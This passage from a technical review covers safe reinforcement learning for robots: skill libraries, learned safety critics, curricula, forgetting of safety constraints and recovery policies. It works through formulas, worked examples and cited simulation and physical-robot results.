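These tests protect the task the agent is working on. An improved skill must pass on the layouts where it used to fail and then in the full task, but the rules do not require retesting every other task that uses it. Copying a skill into a new program leaves the old program intact, but changing a shared skill could still break another task that uses it.

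The checks within the program also miss failures. Late in the development of the tool-storage task, 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed every stage check. The simulator's scoring detected them, but a robot in a home would have no such scoring.

Sun and colleagues measured development time in versions and hours. Simple stacking tasks came close to full success within three to seven versions, while the hardest tasks took 25 to 69. In four tasks added later, 39 percent of the task-specific functions were exact copies from other tasks, which probably saved work. But they did not time a robot that relearned each task from scratch, so the study does not show that local repair is faster.

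### Practising before the task is known

ReSkill improves a skill after a given task has gone wrong. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, instead had a team of language-model agents invent practice tasks before anyone assigned a real one. The system prefers tasks that combine objects and skills in new ways and are neither trivial nor hopeless. It scores difficulty as

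4r(1 − r)

where r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. The score is 1 when r is 0.5, but only 0.36 when r is 0.9 and 0.19 when r is 0.05.

After a successful run, the system saves useful pieces of the code as skills. After a failure, one agent finds the first step that went wrong, names a likely cause and suggests a correction, which the system stores as a lesson. Failures can also lead to new skills. When the robot could not lift a tissue box, for example, the system drafted a function that moves the grasp toward the object's centre. Fifty rounds of practice in one simulator produced 27 skills and 121 lessons.

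New skills enter the library immediately, labeled "experimental". A skill becomes "verified" if it has succeeded at least half the time after three or more uses. The system hides a skill if it has succeeded no more than a fifth of the time after ten or more uses. This is a much weaker test than ReSkill's. A skill that works 30 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of being verified after its first three uses, because it needs only two successes, although later failures can reverse the decision.

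On one benchmark, an ordinary coding agent succeeded in 23.2 percent of runs. Adding the skills from practice raised this to 32.3 percent, while adding skills from randomly chosen practice tasks raised it to only 24.7 percent. The full team of agents, which also checks each step and retries, reached 36.3 percent without any practice and 44.3 percent with it. More of the total improvement came from checking and retrying than from the skills.

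Practice used about 30 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ordinary agent would do as well if it used that computation for extra attempts instead. Its success rate was 26.0 percent, well below the 32.3 percent it achieved with the skills. This comparison is useful because it includes the computation used for practice, which a simple comparison of success rates leaves out.

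However, some earlier abilities got worse. In a second simulator, the new skills raised the ordinary agent's success at closing things from 36 to 62 percent but lowered its success at picking things up from 23 to 14 percent. Picking also fell when the full team used the skills, from 45 to 37 percent. The library still contained all the original functions, but Zhang and colleagues note that a skill can do harm when the system retrieves it for a task it does not fit.

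Both agent systems learn mostly from failing to complete a task. When a failure could hurt someone, testing a skill repeatedly before deciding to keep it may cause several accidents.

### A teacher that removes the training wheels

A single policy can also learn safety lessons in sequence, without added modules, by training under changing conditions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compared this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with only knee pads. Their automated teacher has a fixed set of interventions that rescue the learner when it gets close to danger. The teacher learns when to switch between interventions by training many learners and measuring their final performance. Pre-training a safety critic on an easier task is similar, but does not need a teacher to rescue the learner.

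In one test, the learner had to cross a frozen lake, a 10-by-10 grid with dangerous squares. A soft intervention moved it back one step, and a hard one sent it back to the start. Learners that trained only with the hard intervention explored too little and never reached the goal. Those that trained only with a soft one reached it only 83 to 85 percent of the time, because they had learned to rely on an easy rescue. The best curriculum began with a soft intervention and then switched to the hard one.

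| Test | Training | Final success | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |
| Frozen lake | Learned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Moon landing | No teacher | 88.5% | 1,251.0 |
| Moon landing | Learned curriculum | 89.2% | 1.7 |

The curriculum removed almost all failures during training without making the final policy worse. But the teacher first had to train 30 learners for 110,000 steps each on the lake (3.3 million steps in total) and about 140 learners for 1.5 million steps each on the moon landing (about 210 million). If only one robot used the curriculum, this would enormously increase the total number of training steps. The extra training is easier to justify if many robots use the same curriculum, and Turchetta and colleagues found that the landing curriculum also worked for learners with noisier sensors or a smaller network.

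The failure counts exclude crashes in each learner's final test, which ran without interventions and gave the teacher a measure of its curriculum's quality. The designers also had to specify the interventions, including how close to danger the learner could get before each one acted. Such a curriculum therefore teaches the robot to avoid hazards that somebody has already located.

### Forgetting a safety rule

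A policy that keeps learning may lose what it learned earlier, because a neural network uses the same numerical weights for all its tasks, and changing them for a new task can spoil an old one. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether policies also forget safety rules. A simulated robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated the sequence, with 2 million steps for each task. A coffee mug always stood between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

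One of the methods was constrained policy optimisation, a standard form of safe reinforcement learning. Violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. This first jump might have come from the arm moving past the mug in an unfamiliar way. The robot then spent 4 million steps on the drawer and the tap. When the button task returned, violations jumped again, which is better evidence that the robot had forgotten how to push the button without tipping the mug.

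*Elastic weight consolidation* is a common way to reduce forgetting. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

loss = loss on the new task + sum of (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old behaviour depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2 and a weight moves by 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 when Fᵢ is 10 and 0.001 when Fᵢ is 0.1. The network can still learn, but mainly by changing weights that the old task hardly used.

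Coursey and colleagues combined this with a second penalty that subtracted five times the safety cost from the reward. The combination avoided the jumps in violations, but the robot rarely completed its tasks.

| Method | Task success | Forgetting score | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| Weight consolidation without safety | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
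| Constrained policy optimisation | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Weight consolidation with a safety penalty | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Safe learning with an automatically adjusted penalty | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |

The robot received a 450-point penalty at every step while a mug lay on its side, so the safest strategy was probably to stay away from the mug, and therefore from the target behind it. The forgetting score measures lost task success, not added violations, so a robot that never learned the tasks can score very well. The penalties also varied widely. For ordinary reinforcement learning, their standard deviation was more than twice the average.

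Remembering and succeeding conflicted less in a test where a simulated running robot had to keep to a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. Weight consolidation with a safety penalty had a lower cost than constrained policy optimisation (393 against 496), less forgetting (0.18 against 0.59) and slightly more reward. But this task is forgiving, because a robot that runs badly rarely runs fast enough to exceed the limit.

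Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting weights less strongly if those weights had contributed to dangerous behaviour. This didn't reliably reduce violations. The network can forget dangerous behaviour more easily without remembering safe behaviour any better.

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) likewise found more forgetting with constrained policy optimisation than with weight consolidation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) adjusted the constraints to current and predicted conditions, which led to fewer violations but lower reward than fixed constraints. Its experiments test how well a robot copes with change, not what it remembers.

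The experiments on forgetting changed the task or the robot's body but kept the same safety rule throughout. They therefore don't show whether a network that has learned not to spill a bowl's contents would start spilling again after learning to keep the bowl from sliding. A designer who has just discovered that the bowl can slide needs to know this, and could find out by measuring spills before and after the extra training.

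### Separate modules or one network

A single network trained with weight consolidation needs less memory than a library only once training has finished. During training, the version Coursey and colleagues used stores a copy of the weights and an importance value for every weight after each task. That is two network-sized sets of numbers per task, while a library needs one policy network per skill if all the networks are the same size. Replaying old experience, another way to prevent forgetting, ran out of memory on the two larger benchmarks.

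Modules largely avoid forgetting, because training a new one need not change the others. But the robot can select the wrong module, which becomes a greater risk as skills are added, or handovers between modules can fail. When Sun and colleagues ran eight further tasks on a physical robot, it failed in 18 of 80 trials, four of them because one stage ended too early or too late for the next. A designer can test such handovers one at a time, whereas a change to a shared network can affect any earlier behaviour.

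The evidence on learning speed is uneven, and some of these studies measured little besides final success.

| Study | Evidence on learning speed | Measure it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Vats and colleagues | Learning curves for recovery over 200,000 steps | Cost of adding new failure modes, for a whole group at once |
| Rietz and colleagues | Steps until each controller levels off | Steps to task competence |
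| Sun and colleagues | Hours and versions, with no comparison to relearning | None directly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final success only, with one comparison at equal computation | Total training, in tokens instead of steps |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Learning curves for the lake, final success for the landing | Failures during training |
| Coursey and colleagues | Reward and cost throughout training | Failures during training |

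The results of Rietz and colleagues are the most direct support for learning safety first, since their placing controller needed about 40 percent fewer steps, but both versions they compared were modular. None of the six studies trained a library and a single continually learning network on the same tasks with the same budget. Any comparison of how much forgetting harms the single network and how much bad handovers harm the library is therefore between different robots doing different jobs.

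## Simulation experiments with learned failure predictors

In the stirring library, people chose what to measure for each failure and how much risk would trigger a prevention skill. A safety critic instead learns to estimate risk from the failure signal, so designers only have to recognise a failure once it has happened. However, the signal does not show which earlier decisions contributed to the failure. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses this problem, and its tests include a simulated reaching task.

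### From one spill to a risk estimate

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trace failures back to earlier actions with a Bellman equation, much as an ordinary critic does with rewards:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The failure signal I(s) is 1 if the robot has just failed and 0 otherwise. After a failure, the risk is 1 and the run ends. In any other state, the risk is the average risk of taking the next action a′ in the next state s′, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

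Suppose a wide stroke leaves the spoon against the rim of the bowl. The robot then pulls the spoon up, which leaves a ball balanced on the edge. The next movement knocks the ball out half the time and otherwise back into the bowl, after which nothing else goes wrong. With γ = 0.7, the default in these experiments, the risks are:

| Action | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Move while a ball is on the edge | 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) | 0.35 |
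| Pull the spoon up from the rim | 0.7 × 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Make the wide stroke | 0.7 × 0.245 | 0.17 |

If all estimates start at 0, the first spill raises only the estimate for the last movement. The next time a ball lands on the edge, that higher estimate raises the one for pulling the spoon up, and a later attempt raises the one for the wide stroke. In practice, each update moves an estimate only part of the way, so the process takes many spills. Unlike a barrier function, a critic can still lower its estimate if the movement later proves harmless.

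The robot uses these estimates to reject actions above a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and the policy would choose the wide stroke 60 percent of the time, a medium stroke (risk 0.06) 30 percent, and a short stroke (risk 0.01) 10 percent. The robot rejects the wide stroke, then chooses the medium one 75 percent of the time and the short one 25 percent. If every candidate is above the threshold, the robot takes the least risky one.

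The discount also limits how early the critic can flag a failure. A failure that is certain to happen in six steps has a risk of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the robot rejects the action. At seven steps the risk is about 0.08, and the robot accepts the action.

### Practising where failure is tolerable

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic while a simulated robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm. The robot favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because they provide the most information about where actions become unsafe. It then learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. As with the barrier function, the robot can keep the critic when the task changes.

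In a navigation test, the robot could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around. It fell into the lava only about 1 percent of the time while learning. It took the detour with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

Two four-legged robots practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. The robot with a critic fell about 5 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as the one without, and it learned faster and more steadily. The other robot's reward kept collapsing because it tried new ways of running that made it fall, which ended the run early. Both robots had practised the easier task, so practice doesn't explain the difference.

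The results were less favourable on the manipulation test. A simulated five-fingered hand practised giving a cube a quarter turn, then had to turn it an extra eighth of a turn. The hand dropped the cube least often with the critic, but the unconstrained learner became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the critic as sometimes overly cautious on this task.

The speed-up on the quadruped is a reduction in the steps needed to become competent at the new task, not counting pre-training. The failure rates also exclude pre-training, when the robot has to fail for the critic to learn anything. How often a physical robot would fail in total would depend heavily on how many of these failures could happen in simulation instead.

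### What pre-training has to cover

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the robot's discounted risk stays below the threshold throughout the second phase, however its policy changes. They make four assumptions for the proof, though not for the experiments:

- The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action it has encountered.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.
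- An action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- Pre-training covers every state and action that the robot meets later.

The assumption about immediate failure rules out small, repeated risks, which matter in practice. If a robot has a 4 percent chance of failing at every step, its discounted risk is about 0.085, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow its actions even though it has a 98 percent chance of failing within 100 steps. The threshold therefore limits risk only over the next few steps.

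The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy because the robot is learning something new. A quadruped that has practised at 0.3 metres per second probably has little experience of the positions its legs reach at 0.4. In another version of the test, the researchers kept the practice speed but increased the friction under the feet by 25 percent. The same stride in the same position could then have a different result, so even a critic with complete coverage could be wrong. The low failure rates in these tests are evidence that a neural network can extend its estimates to somewhat different conditions, but they do not support the theorem, because the tests probably violated its assumptions.

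*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found that results varied greatly with pre-training. Its robots switch to a pre-trained safety policy when they detect danger. With one policy they made no mistakes in three training runs, and with the worst they made more than 25. In a test based on balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the robot had detected the danger but reacted too late. Just before a typical failure, several critics that estimated the same risk disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had little practice in those states. Such disagreement could serve as a warning that the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

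Poor coverage can also make a robot too cautious to learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied simulated agents that had to move around a block or through a narrow passage. Each agent used recorded demonstrations, some that reached the goal and some that hit an obstacle, to learn a *safe set* of states it could enter while exploring. In the simplest task, an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations failed to reach the goal, so its safe set shrank, which made reaching the goal even less likely. Eventually it treated every movement as unsafe and stayed at the start.

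Quessy and colleagues fixed this by deleting recent episodes from the agent's memory when its average reward was too low, a method they call *optimistic forgetting*. The agent then needed only 25 demonstrations. An agent that controlled its acceleration instead of its speed had failed with any number of demonstrations, but with optimistic forgetting it learned from 125. However, the published learning curves show reward, not collisions. Deleting low-reward episodes could also delete evidence of danger, though this matters less when most of those episodes come from an agent that stays still.

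The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In another test, every agent had 200 demonstrations, either from a hand-written controller or from a policy that had explored without a specific task. The agents with the controller's demonstrations learned faster at first, but after 50 episodes the others had a larger safe set. The exploration took 4 million steps, and the researchers still had to add a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal.

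### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic with little data may underestimate the danger of an unfamiliar action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by making the critic overestimate risk. Training minimises

½ (Q − target)² − α · ( average Q for actions the policy would choose − average Q for recorded actions )

The squared term is the ordinary Bellman error. The rest raises the estimated risk of actions the policy now prefers and lowers it for actions the robot has already taken, and α sets the strength of this effect. Suppose the robot has only pushed a block slowly and the policy starts to favour fast pushes. Training raises the estimated risk of a fast push, even though no block has fallen over. As the robot gradually makes faster pushes, they are added to the recorded data, the two averages move closer together and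 the extra caution fades.

The risk threshold also changes during training:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate)

With an allowed rate of 3 percent, a recent rate of 1 percent and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises above 3 percent, the threshold becomes negative and almost no action passes. The robot then draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

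Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulations, each with an allowed failure rate of 3 percent. In two of them, a Franka Panda robot arm had to push an upright block to a target without toppling it or keep the block inside a rectangle. The other three covered navigation and a walking quadruped. The method reduced failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Some of the earlier methods also came close to zero failures eventually, so much of the benefit came early in training.

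The robots failed quite often even when the allowed failure rate was zero, because an untrained critic makes large errors whatever limit the designer sets. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a robot that learns entirely by trial, with only a yes-or-no signal, must fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid.

Their theory limits failures but doesn't rule them out. If the allowed rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of samples so far, total failures grow at most in proportion to √t. Training a robot 100 times as long then raises the limit on total failures tenfold, so the limit on failures per step falls to a tenth.

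### Does a critic slow learning down?

In the same experiments, task reward rose more slowly when the limit on failures was stricter. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy can be from the best one after T updates:

shortfall ≤ log|A| / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)²T) + K · (λ₀ + λ₁ + … ) / (ηT)

|A| is the number of actions and η the learning rate. The first two terms also apply to ordinary reinforcement learning. The last is the price of safety. It adds up the penalty weights λ, which measure how strongly the safety limit affected each update, and multiplies them by

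K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)²

where χ is the allowed failure rate and δ limits how much the policy may change in one update.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a stricter limit makes K larger, but the effect is tiny. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K is about 5,601 whether χ is 3 percent or zero. The slower learning in their experiments more likely came from larger penalty weights and from the useful actions that the robot rejected. They also argue that the sum of the penalty weights stays bounded because λ keeps decreasing, but λ must also approach zero fast enough. If it settled at 0.1, the sum would grow in proportion to T and the safety constraint's effect on learning would never disappear.

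The quadruped's faster learning is consistent with all of this, since the theorem gives a worst case and allows for a critic that helps. The quadruped's critic had also done most of its learning before the new task began, whereas the conservative critic starts untrained and learns alongside the task. The value of the rejected actions also matters. For the quadruped, many of them led to falls that would have ended the run and its reward. Turning a cube, however, requires the fingers to loosen their grip, so a critic that rejects every loose grip probably also rejects movements the task needs.

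The conservative critic learns from the same samples as the policy and needs no separate safety training. At the 3 percent limit, the policy's reward rose about as fast as an unconstrained learner's. This suggests that learning safety and a task together need not be slow, although each test had only one failure mode.

### Learning safe movements from past failures

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) learns a set of safe movements from recorded data, whereas a critic only rejects bad actions. It was tested on simulated grasping tasks inspired by the board game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the sides. A script controlled the arm for at least a million recorded steps, each labelled with whether the arm touched the box.

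Earlier methods learned useful movements from successful recordings only. Slack and colleagues found that a model trained this way could still give unsafe actions a high probability, because its training data contained no examples of unsafe actions. They trained their model to make safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. A new policy then learned each task by choosing among the model's movements. The table gives averages over six test tasks, calculated from the published results for each.

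| Method | Success | Violations in 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 0.4% | 1,609 |
| Movements learned from successful recordings | 15.8% | 1,757 |
| SAFER | 60.6% | 473 |

One task accounts for 60 percent of the violations in the middle row. SAFER learned the tasks much faster and more safely than the other methods. However, the step count excludes the recorded data, and 50,000 steps are too few to show how well the other methods would eventually do. The robot did not need a failure signal during the new tasks, but it did need labelled examples of touching the box, so this method transfers knowledge of a familiar failure to new objects and containers.

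In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) save every action that takes the robot from danger back to safety in one step, along with a few features of the situation. The system groups similar situations. If the robot is in danger again and its intended action isn't among those saved for similar situations, it instead repeats the saved action that earned the most reward. This resembles a prevention skill but needs no separate training.

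In the manipulation tasks, adding the stored actions to a standard constrained method reduced failures by 86 percent when an arm had to push a block without toppling it, and by 20 percent when a hand had to turn an egg without crushing it. It made no difference when the hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. A single action may not be enough to save a falling pen, and the system cannot store a rescue that takes several steps. The designers also had to provide a measure of danger, such as the force on the egg.

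### Earlier warnings

More recent work gives the robot more time to react. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a simulated quadruped will fail within a fixed number of steps. They label every state after a run ends, so the critic does not have to pass the failure signal back one step at a time. Labels for distant failures carry less weight because they are less reliable. With the published settings, a failure 20 steps away counts 36 percent as much as one that has just happened.

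Five critics predict safety separately, and the robot relies on the most pessimistic predictions. If the predicted safety of an action is too low, the robot changes the action just enough to correct this, instead of rejecting it and drawing another. The policy also learns to choose actions that need little correction, which should reduce the problem that Rietz and colleagues found when they added a constraint after training.

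Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a predictor designed for humanoid robots. They trained the critic only on flat ground, then pushed the robot at random on flat and uneven ground.

| Ground | Predictor | Failures missed | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | New critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30.0 steps |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12.1 steps |
| Uneven | New critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 24.8 steps |
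| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 16.8 steps |

The new critic missed fewer failures and gave earlier warning, but it raised more false alarms. The published overall accuracy is only 55 to 62 percent for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two than for judging how reliable either one is.

A prediction horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. With a one-step horizon the robot often reacted too late, and with 50 steps the critic was harder to train and too cautious. The best horizon for stirring or pushing might be quite different, because a bowl can slide for several seconds before it reaches the edge of a table.

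As the robot improves, failures become rare and a critic trained on recent experience may forget them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep failures in a separate memory, which supplies 80 percent of the examples in each training batch. This could also help when designers add failure modes one at a time, but the study did not test that.

### Measuring how close a failure is

A yes-or-no failure label is the same for a block about to topple as for one standing upright. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) argues that safety values learned from such labels cannot show which of two actions is safer until just before failure. It recommends using a *margin* instead, a number that changes smoothly as the robot approaches failure.

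Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, used a margin to stop a robot hand from dropping objects. The margin is 30 centimetres minus the object's distance from the hand, so it is negative once the object has fallen. They first trained a policy in simulation to move an object to any reachable position in the hand. They then froze that policy and spent a few hours training a second network to correct its actions.

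Both networks worked on a physical hand without further training. With a motion-capture system tracking the object, the correction reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. The trade-off resembles the one in the 2020 cube test, but the loss in performance was small, and a designer can adjust the strength of the correction after training. The result also supports training the task first and adding safety later, at least for a single failure mode. The margin measures only dropping, so the correction would not keep the hand from crushing a fragile object.

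*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) avoids using a predictor by restricting the hand to movements designed to keep hold of the object. The robot learned from fewer samples than with standard reinforcement learning. This approach works when the designers understand a failure well enough to exclude it in advance, as they do with joint limits.

For failures that are harder to measure, a general-purpose model can estimate the margin from images. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) needs only one label per run, recording whether anything unsafe happened. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scores every frame for factors such as how close an obstacle is and how much room the robot has to move. The system combines these scores and adjusts them to match the labels, and a safety critic learns from the result. The policy learns only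 from the task reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and learns only to become safer elsewhere.

This approach reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57 percent in five tests and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with an earlier method that subtracts a safety penalty from the reward everywhere. Four of the tests involved navigation or fetching objects, and the fifth used a Franka arm that reached for things on a table. The improvement in both measures suggests that much of the conflict between safety and performance came from applying the penalty where there was no danger.

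*SafeDojo* (2026) also improves large robot models, but lets them practise in a learned video simulation, where a predictor estimates the probability of contact at each step. On a physical Franka arm, it had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks. Practising in simulation avoids real accidents, provided the simulation reproduces them.

The questions in *ShieldVLA* are themselves a list of dangers, which can be incomplete. Tayal and Nambi partly automate extending it. Their system looks for pairs of frames in which the safe frame scored worse than the unsafe one, then prompts a larger model to propose a new question that would have ranked the pair correctly. This can reveal dangers the original questions missed, but only if someone has labelled the run as unsafe.

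## Experiments in which physical robots learn from failures

Contact is hard to simulate, so a policy that works in a simulator can fail on a physical robot. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method that learns to fit a wrench onto a nut entirely in simulation. With the largest wrench, the method succeeded in 83 percent of simulated attempts but only 30 percent of attempts on a physical arm.

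Practice on a physical robot is more realistic, but each failure takes somebody's time and may damage the arm. Ak and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training stirring skills before transferring them to a physical robot.

Another drawback is the small number of trials. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested each of six methods in three three-hour sessions, so 54 hours of robot time produced three results per method. Researchers also tend to choose failures that they can repeat cheaply. In one task from *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a robot pushes an object past a wall, and the experiment treats any physical collision as if it had broken the object.

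### A surgical robot with two policies

Both of these 2026 systems build on the design in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). A task policy learns from the task reward alone, and a recovery policy learns to lower the risk estimated by a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues. Before each movement, the critic estimates the risk of the action that the task policy proposes. If the risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. This design resembles the stirring library, except that one recovery policy covers every failure and a learned critic replaces the hand-chosen measurements.

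The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, whose arms are expensive and delicate. The robot had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues first recorded 6,000 steps in which they placed the tool at random and drove it toward the nearest obstacle. The tool was in collision in 649 of those steps. The critic and the recovery policy learned from these recordings before the task policy began to practise, and kept learning afterwards.

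Over three runs, the surgical robot achieved about three times as many successes per collision as it did with the next best method. All the remaining collisions happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed the danger. In a simulated test where a gripper had to pull one block out from among others, more than 95 percent of failures happened after the recovery policy had taken over, so a better recovery policy would have helped there but not on the surgical robot.

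The task policy also has to learn from movements it did not choose. Suppose it proposes a move to the left, into an obstacle, and the recovery policy lifts the tool instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the lift as the result of proposing "left", so the task policy learns that this proposal gets it no closer to the target. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task in the simulated block test.

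The simulations also compare separate and joint learning more fairly than the stirring experiment did. Five earlier methods trained one policy for both the task and safety. They used the same underlying learning algorithm, four of them had the same pre-trained critic, and the researchers tuned their penalty weights. The two-policy design had 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the best of them, although in the block tests this required a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model. But each test had only one failure signal, so the results don't show whether joint learning gets harder as the number of safety objectives grows.

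### Rehearsing failures before practice

Li and colleagues start with a robot that can already do its task moderately well. A person controls the arm remotely to record three kinds of demonstration: completing the task, escaping from a near-failure, and failing. The task demonstrations train the task policy, and the escapes train the recovery policy. The task and failure demonstrations train a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will develop and whether each future step will count as a failure.

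During practice, the system uses the world model to simulate the task policy's next few steps and adds up the predicted failures:

risk = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

Here cᵢ is the failure prediction for i steps ahead and H is the number of steps simulated. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the predictions for the present step and the next two are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The risk is then 0 + 0.09 + 0.324, or about 0.41. If the limit is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over now, two steps before the likely collision.

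Looking ahead step by step with a world model can help prevent failures. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with the kind of critic used in *Recovery RL*, the number of episodes with failures rose by 92 percent in a simulated task with a rolling ball and by 14 to 32 percent in three tasks that involved pushing objects.

The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy practises. Li and colleagues had too few examples of failure to keep training the recovery policy, and they found that keeping it fixed made practice safer. The drawback is that the world model doesn't learn from new kinds of failure that occur during practice.

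A Franka arm practised three tasks for 50 episodes each. The tasks were to push an object treated as fragile to a target behind a wall, to push an object while a person moved a decorative flower around at random, and to kick a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. The arm had 73.1 percent fewer failures on average than with the same learning method without the world model and recovery policy. This figure comes from a chart of failing state-action pairs, so one long accident may count several times.

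Li and colleagues also report that their own robot's performance rose by 11.3 percent on average after practice. The table shows the task scores for both robots.

| Task | Without safety components: before → after | With safety components: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 (+7.5%) | 350 → 364 (+3.9%) |
| Moving flower | 263 → 308 (+17.4%) | 321 → 385 (+19.6%) |
| Ball on turf | 513 → 616 (+20.1%) | 579 → 639 (+10.4%) |

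By the same calculation, the robot without safety components improved by 15.0 percent. The robot with these components started with higher scores in all three tasks, perhaps because the recovery policy was already preventing failures, and finished with higher scores in two. The starting scores varied so much between attempts, with standard deviations above 120, that these differences may be partly due to chance. The safety components therefore seem to have reduced final performance little, if at all, but there is no sign they made the robot learn faster.

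In simulation, three standard methods that learn the task and safety jointly did far worse than the separate design when they started from the same pre-trained policy. In one pushing task, their final scores ranged from 95 to 421, compared with 4,594 for the separate design. Li and colleagues suspect that the joint objective pulls the policy away from situations where its earlier training is useful. If so, joint learning is a poor way to add safety to a skill the robot already has, which is what designers need to do when they discover a failure late.

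The researchers defined every failure themselves and steered the arm into the ones they expected it to meet. They recorded 40 to 80 trajectories for the three kinds of demonstration, which took 10 to 20 minutes per kind, or 30 to 60 minutes per task. The person with the flower made the timing of danger unpredictable, but not its type. Li and colleagues did not test failures outside the demonstrations, and they list generalising to unseen failure modes as a goal for later work.

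### A critic that estimates its own reliability

Bharadhwaj and colleagues made their critic overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Shithil and Liu instead have the critic estimate how reliable each risk prediction is. For every proposed action, their critic produces four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The risk depends only on m:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The other three describe how well the training data support that prediction:

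uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν behaves roughly like a count of supporting observations. Suppose an action has an m of −2, an α of 2 and a β of 0.5 in two different positions, so the risk is 12 percent in both. ν might be 5 in a familiar position, which gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and 0.5 in an unfamiliar one, which gives 1.0. In the main experiment, the recovery policy took over if the risk reached 0.65 or the uncertainty reached 0.45, so the robot would go ahead in the familiar position and back away in the unfamiliar one.

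To discourage overconfidence, training adds a penalty proportional to

|prediction error| × (2ν + α)

Training then penalizes a wrong prediction more if the critic gave it strong support. But the penalty applies only to situations in the training data, so training does not guarantee high uncertainty in situations that nobody recorded.

Shithil and Liu tested this partly by training critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of one failure, in which the robot got stuck between two video ports. The critics' uncertainty on 50 further recordings was highest with 20 training recordings and lowest with 200. Uncertainty should fall with more examples, as it did here, but even the smallest training set contained 20 recordings of the failure.

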